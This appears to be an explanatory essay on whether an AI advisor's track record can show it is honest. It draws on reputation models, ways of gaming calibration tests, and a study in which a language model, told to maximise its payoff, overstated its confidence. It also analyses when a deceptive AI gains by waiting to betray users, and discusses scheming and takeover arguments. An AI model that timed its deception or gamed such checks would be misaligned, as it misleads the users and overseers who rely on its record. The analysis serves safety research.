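Good advice on a mid-sized decision is some evidence that an advisor is honest. Suppose that 60 of the 100 deceptive advisors would betray a user for £100 million or less, while the other 40 would wait for a larger sum. If the trustees follow the advisor on a £100 million decision and later confirm that the advice was good, they can rule out the 60, and the chance that their advisor is deceptive falls from 1% to 0.4%. A user who raises the stakes gradually, and waits for the results each time, learns more than one who goes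 straight from £100,000 to £500 million. But no number of £100 million decisions would expose the remaining 40.

If the advisor couldn't tell large decisions from small ones, it would have to treat them alike. Its behaviour on small decisions would then be a fair sample of its behaviour overall, and a deceptive advisor could not betray its users on large decisions without also risking exposure on small ones, where it has little to gain.

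### Whether the same argument rules out trusting people

One might object that if this argument rules out trusting the advisor, it seems to rule out trusting anyone. A fund's treasurer with a clean 20-year record could also be waiting for a large enough sum to steal, and the formula is the same for people as for machines.

But a person's track record is rarely the only reason to trust them. A treasurer who steals £500 million can go to prison, and a court can seize whatever is left of the money. These penalties deter some people from stealing, most strongly when the sums are large, which is also when a track record is weakest as evidence. The trustees could sue the company that supplies an AI advisor, so the company has a reason to test it carefully. But the threat of a lawsuit would deter the advisor only if it cared what happened to the company.

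People's motives are also fairly well known. A dishonest treasurer probably wants money, perhaps for a relative or to pay off a debt, so auditors can look for links between the treasurer and whoever receives the fund's payments. An AI system's hidden aim could be something no auditor would think to look for, and the loan company might serve that aim without leaving a personal profit to trace.

A human treasurer also has limited time. A career lasts perhaps 40 years, and the treasurer may need the money long before it ends. One who planned to steal would probably have done so at one of the better opportunities in the first 20 years. The betrayal rate for dishonest treasurers is therefore well above zero, which makes a clean record stronger evidence of honesty. An AI advisor does not need money for retirement, and if it follows a rule of misleading users only about very large sums, even its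 maker's plans to replace it would not make it act early.

These are differences of degree, since treasurers do sometimes steal, and some wait a long time first. A well-run fund therefore would not let even a trusted treasurer move £500 million on one signature. A fund could trust an AI advisor on similar terms, with the track record as one reason among several. But the AI is riskier in one respect, because thousands of funds might consult copies of the same model, and if one copy were waiting for a large enough sum, the others probably would be too. Treasurers at different funds are different people, so one thief among them is little evidence about the rest.

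## How a good record can be manufactured

The calculations so far assumed that the trustees' 1,000 results were genuine and complete, and that somebody other than the advisor had judged them. A record can mislead if any of these assumptions is false, or even if they all hold, because the advisor may be waiting for a larger decision before it deceives anyone. The table lists four kinds of misleading record.

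| Kind of record | How it misleads | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Earned honestly, then betrayed | Every result is real, but the advisor will act differently when the stakes are high enough | Nothing in the record, so the trustees need other evidence about the advisor |
| Selected | The results are real, but somebody has left out the failures | A count of all the attempts, including the abandoned ones |
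| Fabricated | Some of the results never happened | Confirmation from a source the advisor does not control, such as the fund's bank |
| Self-graded | The advisor decides what counts as a success | An outside judge, using a standard that the trustees set beforehand |

Fabricating results is the simplest way to manufacture a good record, and Ponzi schemes depend on it. The trustees can catch fabricated results on small decisions by checking their bank statements, but they would lose that protection if they also let the advisor write the fund's accounts. Selection and self-grading are harder to notice because every result in the record may be real.

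### The stock-tip letters

Someone with no skill can produce a perfect record by selection. *Pseudo-mathematics and financial charlatanism*, a web article on misleading investment claims, describes an advisor who writes to 10,240 people. Half the letters predict that a security will go up, and half predict that it will go down. A month later, the advisor drops the 5,120 people who got the wrong prediction and writes to the rest, again predicting a rise to half of them and a fall to the other half. After ten rounds, ten people have seen ten correct predictions in a row, and they may be ready to hand over their savings.

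The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg looked for a real case and found no evidence of one. According to his *Betting On Math*, the nearest thing was a 2008 television programme in which the magician Derren Brown sent horse-racing tips to thousands of Britons and ended up with one person who believed in the system.

The people in the story received every prediction before the event, so watching a record build up does not rule out selection. Seeing ten correct predictions is still real evidence of skill, because any one recipient had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of it. But hardly any strangers can call the market ten months in a row, so a trick or a lucky streak remains the more likely explanation. A newcomer who sees only one of the ten surviving records has no evidence of skill, because the scheme was certain to produce such records.

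In a research paper with the same title as the web article, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) suggest that investors demand a run of successes too long for anyone to produce this way at a profit. The trustees' record easily passes that test, because the scheme would have needed about 10³⁰¹ recipients if each of the 1,000 decisions had been a coin toss. But Bailey and colleagues warn that someone with a little skill may be able to produce a run that is too long for someone with none. If an advisor is wrong 1% of the time, a supplier with 23,000 customers could expect one of them to see 1,000 correct decisions in a row, and could feature that customer in its advertisements. Trustees who hired the advisor because of the advertisement cannot rule out a 1% failure rate, although trustees who watched their own advisor from the start still can.

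### Trying many and showing one

Investment firms often test a trading strategy by simulating how it would have done on past prices. They commonly measure the result with the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of a safe investment by how much the returns vary. Bailey and colleagues calculated that someone who tries ten strategies with a true ratio of zero on a year of data should expect the best one to show a ratio of 1.57. They also generated 1,000 days of random prices and tried 8,800 trading rules on them. The best rule had a ratio of 1.27, and a statistical test that ignored the other 8,799 gave a less than 1% chance that it was worthless.

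Fund companies do something similar when they start several funds privately and open only some of them to the public. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in this private stage beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk, and that the advantage disappeared once the public could invest. This can happen without anyone lying, because the managers may sincerely believe that they kept the better funds.

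AI developers can select in the same way. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and its rankings are influential in the industry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, though they disclosed this and reported that Cohere had tested private versions too. The main remedy they proposed was to publish every score permanently, including those of versions a company later abandons.

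A company that tests 27 versions of one model gets fewer than 27 independent chances of a lucky score, because the versions tend to get the same questions wrong. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) estimates that 27 related versions are worth between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how alike they are. The paper also examines 394 cases on another leaderboard in which one model ranked just above the next. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to show that the higher model was better, even before allowing for hidden tries. Likewise, copies of one AI advisor that all make the same mistakes will produce fewer lucky records than the same number of unrelated advisors.

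A supplier can also select among a single model's results, since an AI agent can do the same job well on one attempt and badly on the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 99.8%, while the chance of five successes is 17%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 99.8% figure to a customer who needs the agent to succeed every time.

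Keeping the best attempt is sensible when the user can tell which one is best. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), agents built prediction models, and keeping the best of ten attempts raised the typical score by 0.0136 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scoring errors were about twenty times smaller than the differences between attempts, so the gain was real. But the trustees can't make ten £500 million investments and keep the best, so they need to know how the advisor does on a single attempt.

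### When the advisor marks its own work

An advisor that grades itself can build a misleading record without meaning to. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of AI agents that ran a series of research experiments and noted whether each one improved on the best result so far. In one task, the agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results they judged to be improvements really were, and later experiments built on 91% of those supposed improvements.

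In the other task, which was to improve a hardware design, 29% of the results that the agents read as improvements were real improvements, compared with 20% of those they read as failures and 31% of those on which they gave no verdict. The agents' own notes were therefore almost useless for telling which designs were better. These were probably honest errors, but a deceptive advisor could exploit the same arrangement. If the trustees let it choose the standard for judging its currency purchases, it could change the exchange rate used for comparison each time to make the purchase look good, and it would nearly always appear to have saved money.

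### Passing a calibration test in ignorance

When an advisor gives probabilities, a single outcome can't show whether they were right. The usual test is *calibration*, which requires that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. (This is a property of forecasts, separate from calibrated trust.) A forecaster who knows the true probabilities and states them will pass in the long run. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can also pass, whatever happens.

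A forecaster can manufacture a good record by making new forecasts that offset past errors. Suppose a tester checks only whether the average forecast of rain matches how often it rained. If the average is too low, the forecaster can say 100% until it catches up, and if it is too high, the forecaster can say 0%. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, use this example to show how little a forecaster needs to know to pass such a test.

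A calibration test checks each figure separately, so the forecaster needs a better method. Luciano Pomatto's lecture slides *Calibration and Approachability* give one for a rough version of the test, in which the forecaster says only 25% or 75%. The forecaster passes if it rains on at most half of the "25%" days and at least half of the "75%" days. Suppose that after 100 days it has rained on 24 of the 40 "25%" days, which is 4 too many, and on 24 of the 60 "75%" days, which is 6 too few. The forecaster then picks the next forecast at random, saying 25% with probability 6/10 and 75% with probability 4/10.

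If it rains, the first error grows by 0.3 on average and the second shrinks by 0.2. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. When each change is multiplied by the size of its error, the two cancel out (4 × 0.3 = 6 × 0.2), so neither rain nor dry weather can keep pushing the combined error up. The errors still grow by chance, but only roughly in line with the square root of the number of days, so as a share of all days they shrink towards zero.

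The random choice is essential. If the weather could depend on the exact forecast, it might rain whenever the forecast was 50% or less and stay dry otherwise, and nobody could pass. *Que-sais je?* (2017), a blog post on the result, explains that the theorem therefore assumes the day's outcome doesn't depend on which forecast the forecaster randomly picks.

A more demanding test would not necessarily help. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that meets two conditions:

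- The test is unlikely to reject someone who states the true probabilities, whatever those are.
- It uses only the outcomes and forecasts so far.

The forecaster has to know the test in advance and be able to randomize forecasts, but no amount of data will help the tester. Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) extends the result to tests that use the whole infinite series of forecasts and outcomes, provided that a true expert always passes and the test is "Borel", a technical condition that any test people could carry out in practice would meet.

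Several proofs in this field treat the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew nature's probabilities could pass by stating them. A theorem from game theory shows that some random strategy does almost as well without that knowledge. A test that accepts every true expert therefore also accepts false ones.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

A tester can guard against this by requiring a complete theory before any data arrive. The forecaster must say what the forecast would be after every possible series of events, including those that never happen. Pomatto gives an example with swans. Under any theory, the chance that the first *n* swans are all white and a black one turns up later shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The tester picks a value of *n* for which this chance is below 5% under the forecaster's theory, and rejects the theory if the first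 *n* swans are white and a black one turns up later.

A true theory would fail less than 5% of the time. Even if an ignorant forecaster chose at random among many theories, each with its own number, a long enough run of white swans followed by a black one would make them all fail.

The protection may come too late to be useful. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) proved that, if the tester rules out no theory in advance, an ignorant forecaster can delay rejection for any chosen number of periods, even under a test like this one. A forecaster who knew that the trustees planned to decide after ten years could avoid rejection for eleven. Few advisors could write down a complete theory of the economy anyway.

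Comparing forecasters is more practical. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a *cross-calibration* test, which looks at each combination of forecasts separately. Suppose one forecaster often gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise in months when another gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if they keep disagreeing, at least one must fail. In the long run, a true expert is certain to pass, and a false expert tested alongside a true one will fail except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

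Olszewski and Sandroni show that, for tests of complete theories, a set of cases can be small in this sense and still include nearly everything that is likely to happen. Cross-calibration also depends on the advisors disagreeing. If the trustees check one advisor against a second copy of the same model, and the two always give the same forecast, the copies face only the ordinary calibration test. A stricter version of cross-calibration makes it almost impossible for two false experts to pass together when no true expert is present, but it also fails some true experts.

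### Calibrated forecasts that mislead

These theorems don't show that an ignorant forecaster can be useful. In a place where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated and helps nobody decide whether to carry an umbrella. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) describes a place where each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the day before. A forecaster who knows this can give an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. The same forecaster can also stay calibrated while saying only 60% or 40%, by using each number for a mix of days that follow rain and days that follow dry weather.

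A score based on squared errors (lower is better) would separate them, averaging 0.16 for the informative forecasts, 0.24 for the vaguer ones and 0.25 for the forecaster who always says 50%. Tournaments that score forecasters against each other on the same questions, such as those on Metaculus, are therefore much harder to game than a calibration test. The theorems also don't explain how an ignorant advisor could give the trustees 1,000 correct recommendations, since a recommendation to accept one broker's quote is either right or wrong.

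A deceptive advisor is more likely to be well informed, and the main result of Jain and Perchet concerns a forecaster of this kind. They consider a financial platform that knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%. Its users spend more time on the site when they are unsure, so it prefers to announce 15% or 85%. To stay calibrated, it has to mix the two kinds of day. When the true chance is 5%, it says 15% eight times out of nine and 85% the ninth time, and when the true chance is 95%, it does the reverse. The days on which it says 85% then turn out well exactly 85% of the time:

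(8 × 95% + 1 × 5%) ÷ 9 = 85%

The platform tells users that the market will probably do well on one in nine of the days when it is almost certain to do badly. Users could check the platform's calibration forever and find nothing wrong.

In this model every day matters equally, but an advisor to a pension fund could save its false forecasts for the days when the most money was at risk. An ordinary calibration test gives each day the same weight, regardless of the sum involved. The trustees could test large decisions separately, but they make too few of them to learn much from the results.

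### Choosing the questions and changing the outcomes

An advisor can also improve its record by choosing which questions to answer. Suppose it would be right on 99.9% of 900 easy questions and 60% of 100 hard ones. If it answered all of them, it would be right about 96% of the time. If it told the trustees to take the hard ones to a specialist, its record would be 99.9%. Declining to answer is often honest, so the trustees shouldn't penalise every refusal. But they should count the refusals, and treat the record as evidence only about the kinds of question the advisor accepted.

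Vague answers have a similar effect. An advisor can warn that a bond "may come under pressure" and count the warning as a success if the price falls, while nobody will count it as a failure if the price rises. The trustees can prevent this by asking for a figure and a date.

Sometimes following the advice makes it look right. If the advisor recommends selling a rarely traded bond, the fund's own sale may push the price down, which will seem to confirm the recommendation. If it recommends rejecting a fund manager, the trustees may never find out how that manager would have done. An agent that also carries out decisions could deliberately make its own predictions come true, for instance by predicting that a broker will be slow and then sending that broker orders late.

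To guard against this, the trustees could judge the advisor on events that neither it nor the fund can affect, such as a central bank's next interest rate. They could also record some of its forecasts without acting on them. Neither method would help much with the loan company. The fund's £500 million could itself keep the company paying its bills for years, and a forecast that the company was sound would look correct until the money ran out.

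## When a deceiver gains by waiting

A deceptive advisor can also earn its whole record honestly, without any of these methods, and then mislead the user on the one decision it cares about. Whether this strategy benefits the advisor depends on how much more it could gain by betraying the user later than now. Economists have studied this question since the 1980s, mostly with firms, spies and financial advisers in mind.

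The basic model comes from *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985). A user consults an advisor who may be a friend, with the same interests as the user, or an enemy, with opposite ones. They meet repeatedly, and every meeting follows the same steps:

1. The user has to choose between two options, and only the advisor knows which is right. Some meetings have higher stakes than others.
2. The advisor names an option, truthfully or not.
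3. The user acts on the answer, and commits more to it the more likely the advisor seems to be a friend.
4. The user learns which option was right and revises that opinion of the advisor.

A friend always tells the truth, so one lie proves that the advisor is an enemy. The user ignores its advice from then on, so an enemy can deceive the user only once. Whenever an enemy tells the truth, it helps somebody it would rather harm, but it keeps the chance to lie later, when the user may trust it more and have more to lose. It lies when a decision matters so much that no later one is likely to be worth more.

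The user in this model knows that an enemy might be telling the truth for now. A true answer therefore raises the user's trust only if an enemy would have been tempted to lie. This is why the trustees' 1,000 small results were weak evidence of their advisor's honesty.

### The waiting condition

A simpler version shows when waiting pays. Suppose that betrayal pays the advisor in proportion to the stakes, that it can betray the user only once, and that honest advice costs it nothing. The stakes are *S* in this round and grow by a factor *g* each round. Let *d* be the value to the advisor of a gain next round, compared with the same gain now. It is below 1 if somebody might replace the advisor before then, or if the advisor cares less about later gains. If betrayal brings the advisor a share *b* of the stakes, then:

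gain from betraying now = *b* × *S*

gain from waiting one round = *d* × *b* × *g* × *S*

The advisor does better by waiting when *d* × *g* is above 1. With *d* = 0.9, it waits if the stakes grow by 20% a round, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. If they grow by 10%, it betrays the user at once, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. The break-even growth rate for this advisor is about 11%.

The advisor would never act if the stakes grew by 20% a round forever, but a fund has limited money, so growth must eventually slow. Once the trustees have handed over most of the decisions they are willing to hand over, growth falls below 11% and the advisor gains nothing more by waiting. The danger is therefore greatest when the advisor's authority stops growing, which may be when the trustees feel most comfortable with it.

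When the stakes jump, the advisor has to look more than one round ahead. The pension fund's small decisions all put about £100,000 at risk, so *g* was 1 for two years, and by the one-round condition the advisor should have betrayed the trustees on the first day. But suppose it expected a £500 million decision after 1,000 small ones. That prize is 5,000 times as large, so the advisor should wait if *d*¹⁰⁰⁰ × 5,000 is above 1, which requires *d* to be above 0.9915. There are 500 decisions a year, so if *d* reflects only the risk of removal, the advisor should wait even if its chance of lasting each year is as low as 1.4%. If it thought there was only a 10% chance that such a large decision would ever come, it would need a 4.5% chance of lasting each year.

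These results depend on the assumption that a gain 5,000 times as large is worth 5,000 times as much to the advisor. Some aims might have diminishing returns. If the advisor valued gains by their square root, 20% growth would no longer be enough to make it wait, because 0.9 × √1.2 is about 0.99. Other aims might need a minimum sum. A betrayal that gained less would then be worthless to the advisor, so it would lose nothing by waiting. Nobody can tell which applies without knowing what the advisor wants.

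### How little doubt a deceiver needs

Suppose everyone knows that the advisor is an enemy and which meeting will be the last. The enemy would lie at that meeting, so the user would ignore it. It would then have no trust to protect at the meeting before, so it would lie there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. The economist Reinhard Selten made this argument about a chain store that faces a possible rival in each of many towns. The store would like to scare rivals away by starting a price war with the first few. But a price war in the last town would deter no later rivals, so the last rival enters, and by the same logic so do all the others.

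Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt stops the unravelling. In their version, rivals think there is a small chance that the store enjoys price wars. An ordinary store can then imitate one that does, and rivals stay away for fear of a fight. In their worked example, that chance is 10%, and a rival gains as much from entering unopposed as it loses in a price war. The ordinary store would always fight a rival until only four towns were left. By the same formula, with a 1% chance it would do so until seven were left, whether there were 20 towns or 20,000 to begin with.

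*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applies this reasoning to a board that has to fill a post for five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. A second candidate is worth 1 in a term if they follow the board's policy and 0 if they don't, and the board thinks there is a one in three chance that this candidate shares its aims. The board would choose the safe candidate for a single term, but for five terms it starts with the second candidate, because even one with different aims will behave well at first.

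A disguised candidate who holds the post gets 2 from a term of following the board's policy and 3 from a term of betraying it, and gets 1 from each term out of the post. Betraying the board in the third term would bring 3 at once and 1 in each of the last two terms, or 5 in all. Behaving well brings 2 at once and an expected 4 from the last two terms, or 6 in all, so the candidate waits. In the fourth term both choices are worth 4, and the candidate betrays the board half the time. In the fifth term the candidate always betrays the board, because there are no later terms to gain from.

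The board still does well, even though the second candidate is probably a deceiver. It can expect about 4.2 over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate, because it gets several good terms, each term matters equally, and it can switch to the safe candidate after a betrayal. The pension trustees cannot count on doing as well, because one property-loan decision could cost them far more than they gained from 1,000 good recommendations about brokers and currencies.

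### Lies that pass for mistakes

In Sobel's model a single lie reveals the enemy, because a friend is never wrong, but real advisors make honest mistakes. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) extended the model to company insiders and market gurus whose private information is unreliable. The public cannot be sure whether a false announcement was a lie or an error, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". Such an advisor sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

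Evidence of deception can build up slowly. Suppose honest advisors are wrong on 5% of decisions, and a deceptive one is wrong on 7% because it adds a few lies to its honest errors. If a user starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the advisor is deceptive, one wrong answer raises that only to about 1.4%, and each right answer lowers it slightly. On average, it would take about 1,200 decisions for the user to think deception as likely as not, and by then the advisor would have told about 24 lies. It would do best to lie on the largest decisions, since a user who only counts errors gives a large one no more weight than a small one.

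Noise therefore changes the pattern of betrayal as well as its timing. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) observe that in earlier research, a deceiver typically builds trust before exploiting it, which then destroys the trust. In their own model, a spy delays acting on secret information to seem ignorant, which leads the target to act more openly. *Dynamic Deception* (2016) likewise finds that an informed player can conceal its early moves for longer when a rival sees them less clearly. An advisor could take many small gains in work where mistakes are common, such as choosing shares, but it has more reason to save its lie for a single large decision where mistakes are rare.

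Users also have trouble carrying out the punishment that is supposed to keep an advisor honest, which is to stop listening after it lies. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) considers an advisor who is the only expert available, so ignoring it hurts the user too. After a lie, both would rather start again, and the advisor knows this. The paper proves that if threats can be renegotiated in this way, the user cannot get close to the best outcome that firm threats would allow.

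The advisor has less reason to wait if the user might forgive a betrayal, because it could then betray the user again. If there is a 20% chance that the user will trust it just as much in the next round, the advisor waits only if *d* × *g* is above 1.25. Trustees who could not run the fund without their advisor would therefore face more betrayals, which would come earlier and be smaller.

### What suspicion can achieve

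Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, show why it is hard for a wary user to keep distrusting a deceiver that has behaved honestly so far. They study a firm that makes promises to a series of customers, who can see whether it kept its earlier ones. If customers expect a dishonest firm to break its word, every kept promise is evidence that the firm is honest. Suppose customers initially see a 1% chance that the firm is honest, and expect a dishonest firm to break half its promises. Each kept promise doubles the odds that the firm is honest, and after seven the customers will think it probably is.

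Customers can therefore strongly expect betrayal only a limited number of times from a firm that keeps its word. This limit disappears if honest firms sometimes break promises too, because of a strike or an illness. But as long as firms usually know what they can deliver, the rounds of distrust together matter little to a patient firm, so a patient opportunist can earn nearly as much as a firm that could bind itself to keep its promises.

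Suspicion can also distort an honest advisor's advice. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an advisor shares the user's interests but knows the user suspects a bias towards one option. One of Morris's examples is a financial advisor who might be trying to offload surplus stock. A biased advisor recommends the stock more often than an honest one, so recommending it damages the advisor's reputation even if the stock then does well. An honest advisor who hopes to be useful in future may therefore advise against a good investment. If the advisor cares enough about future influence, the advice carries no information.

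Morris separates three effects of judging advisors by their past advice. Biased advisors hold back for fear of exposure, and users learn something about which kind of advisor they have, but honest advisors become less frank. Any of the three can outweigh the others. If the trustees said they would treat any recommendation of a private loan company as a sign of treachery, an honest advisor that wanted to keep its influence with them might steer them away from sound companies.

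*Le Bureau des Légendes*, a model of double agents whom two rival agencies each believe to be their own, concludes that the arrangement always collapses. Both agencies keep learning, the approaching end of the relationship removes the reason to cooperate, and the risk of exposure grows over time. An AI advisor with a hidden aim has an easier task because it has only one side to satisfy. Until the betrayal, it does exactly what that side wants, so there may be nothing to expose.

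### Starting with small stakes

The trustees have some control over *g*, because they decide how quickly to raise the stakes. In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners who are unsure of each other choose together how much to risk, and either can betray the other at any time. They generally start with low stakes and raise them gradually. Their behavior quickly distinguishes trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones, and trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) adds that this is the only pattern that satisfies a strong condition on what partners would agree to if they could renegotiate.

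The waiting condition shows how starting small can expose a deceiver. If the trustees always keep growth in the amount at stake below the break-even rate, a deceptive advisor gains nothing by waiting and does best to betray them straight away, when they can lose only £100,000. The table gives the fastest safe growth rate and the number of steps needed to go from £100,000 to £500 million at that rate.

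| Value to the advisor of a gain next round (*d*) | Fastest safe growth per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 81 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 848 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 8,513 |

The method works well against an impatient deceiver but soon becomes impractical against a patient one. At 500 decisions a year, the bottom row would take 17 years. The trustees would also have to check the result of each round before moving to the next, and the advisor would have to believe that they would never skip ahead. If it expected them to lose patience and bring it a £500 million question, it would wait until then to deceive them.

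Raising the stakes can also serve to delay exposing a biased person. In *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), the person receiving the advice has the hidden bias, but the incentives are similar. A biased person behaves well now because more important decisions lie ahead, so the stakes start low and rise. The greater the possible conflict of interest, the lower they start and the faster they grow. The parties don't try to expose the bias early because both benefit from continuing to communicate.

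Trustees who followed this plan would get good advice from a deceiver for most of the relationship, but its temptation to betray them would be greatest at the end. Slow growth in the stakes leads a deceiver to betray them earlier, when it can do little harm, whereas fast growth gives it a reason to behave well until later. A fund that plans to retire its advisor before the largest decisions might sensibly choose fast growth, but a fund that plans to rely on it for those decisions should not.

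Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, tested the idea with people who played two rounds of a game in which each player could cooperate or cheat. In the theory behind the experiment, some people cooperate on principle if they think the other player is likely to cooperate too. The theory implies that the stakes in the second round should be larger than in the first, "but not too much larger". A fund that went from £100,000 to £500 million in one step would raise the stakes 5,000-fold, which is far too much by this standard.

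Starting small is also useful when the concern is competence rather than betrayal. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) describes firms that place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to find out whether it can fill a large one. A small order is a good test of this because an incompetent supplier cannot choose to do well on it, the way a dishonest one can.

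### The Confidence Game

Most of this theory is about people and firms. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, October 2026) adapted it to AI agents and tested one. In its model, a user has a series of tasks, each worth 1 when completed. The user can do a task personally, which always succeeds but takes effort valued at 0.5, or pay an AI agent 0.1 to try it. The agent knows whether the task is easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance, and tells the user which. Delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%, so a fully informed user would delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones.

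The user does not know whether the agent is honest or how able it is. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees, which it collects even when it fails. The user sees how a task turns out only if they delegate it, so an agent that admits a task is hard loses the fee but avoids a visible failure.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents cannot last in this game. A user who believed that all agents reported honestly would attribute any failure to bad luck, because even easy tasks sometimes fail. A strategic agent could then claim that a hard task was easy, collect the fee and lose no trust if the task failed. The agent would therefore gain by lying, so the user's belief could not be correct.

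How often the agent should bluff depends on its reputation. If the user would go on trusting it after a failure, it should bluff on every hard task. If one failure would cost it the user's trust, it has to compare the fee now with the fee it might lose. Let *w* be the weight it puts on the present round and 1 − *w* the weight on the future. A bluff on a hard task earns the fee now and fails 85% of the time, so it pays to bluff every time if:

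*w* > 0.85 × (1 − *w*)

This is true when *w* is above 0.46. An agent more patient than that still bluffs on some hard tasks, because if it never did, the user would excuse every failure and the agent could then bluff without penalty. Making the agent even more patient only makes the user more willing to forgive a failure. It does not reduce how often the agent bluffs. The agent can bluff more, however, if the user trusts it more.

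The researchers then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025. They told it that it was strategic and highly able, gave it the true chance of success on each task, and asked it to maximise its total payoff over two rounds. They posed the question 4,000 times, across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the present. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and almost never played down its chances on an easy one.

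In cases where an ideal strategist would always have bluffed, the model bluffed about 72% of the time. It mostly chose the report with the higher payoff by its own estimates, but those estimates were too pessimistic. It put the chance that the user would delegate after a confident report at 68%, when the user was certain to do so, and it overestimated the risk of losing the user's trust, which was secure. More accurate estimates would have led it to deceive users more often.

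Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed the model's reports would lose 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of this loss, 71%, comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so even a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed could not recover that part. If half the tasks were easy, and the model reported as it did here, a confident claim would mean about a 60% chance of success. That is roughly the point at which delegating stops being worthwhile. A user who understood this could avoid the failures by doing all the work themselves, but would also lose the model's help on easy tasks.

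The effect also appeared on real mathematics questions, where nobody told the model its chance of being right. When asked directly, the model was already overconfident, averaging 82% confidence and 73% accuracy, and the game doubled that gap. Answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% within it.

These results show that a language model can work out when to exaggerate and does so when instructed to pursue a payoff. They do not show that it would adopt such an aim unprompted, since the researchers told it to play a strategic agent. The user was a formula rather than a person, and different wordings of the instructions changed both how much the model bluffed and what it responded to. The 68% loss came from the wording under which manipulation did the least harm, and another wording produced a loss of 85%. The game also had only two rounds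 with equal stakes, so it tested how a model trades a fee against its reputation, but not whether it would wait through 1,000 decisions for a large prize.

### What would make an AI patient or hasty

An AI advisor has no living expenses and does not age, so its *d* depends mainly on what its developer and users do with it. Serving many users could give it even more reason to wait. Suppose copies of one model advise 1,000 pension funds, and a betrayal at any of them would lead the rest to drop it. If the model betrayed one fund early, it would lose its chance at the other 999, so it would do better to wait until it could mislead many of them at about the same time. But if each copy simply lied whenever the sum at stake exceeded a certain amount, the betrayal of the first fund to reach that amount would alert the others.

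Giving an advisor more authority raises *g*. If users hand over larger decisions every year, and newer systems get that authority faster than older ones did, a deceiver gains more by waiting.

The strongest reason to hurry is that developers retrain and replace their models. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that this will happen. If the next model would not share the present one's aim, *d* is 0.9 a month. If it might, some of the value of waiting survives the replacement:

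*d* = 1 − (chance of replacement) × (1 − chance that the successor shares the aim)

If there is an even chance that the AI's successor will share its aims, *d* rises to 0.95, and growth of just over 5% a month is enough to make waiting the better choice. If the chance is 90%, growth of about 1% is enough. Contributors to a discussion of *Making deals with early schemers* on the forum LessWrong disagree about how likely such a successor is. A successor that comes out of similar training might end up with similar aims by default. But that would not help an AI that cared about its own survival, and a developer that failed to give one model the intended aims might fail differently with the next.

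Whether the advisor gains by waiting depends on how predictable its replacement is, as well as how likely. If it knows that the trustees will retire it in March, it can safely wait for the largest decision before then and betray them on that one. If they might retire it at any time, it risks losing its chance whenever it waits, so it should act at once if the stakes stay the same over time. Unpredictable replacement would therefore tend to bring betrayals forward to smaller decisions. Better detection has a similar effect, since an advisor that expected its developer to have a reliable test for hidden aims next year would have little reason to wait beyond this year.

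Published arguments about misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) mostly emphasise the benefits of waiting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, follows Bostrom in arguing that such a system should appear well-behaved until people can no longer modify it or shut it down. This reasoning fits an AI that must overpower everyone, because it would gain nothing from a failed attempt, but the pension fund's advisor could act much sooner.

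Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on models that have hidden aims but are too weak to take over. It imagines a model that automates software engineering in March 2028, whose developers cannot tell whether it is plotting against them. The model is in service only briefly and never attempts a takeover. That December the company deploys a more capable successor, which eventually brings one about. Being replaced does not provoke the earlier model to act, because no attempt would be worth making, so the developers never get the warning that an early betrayal would have given them.

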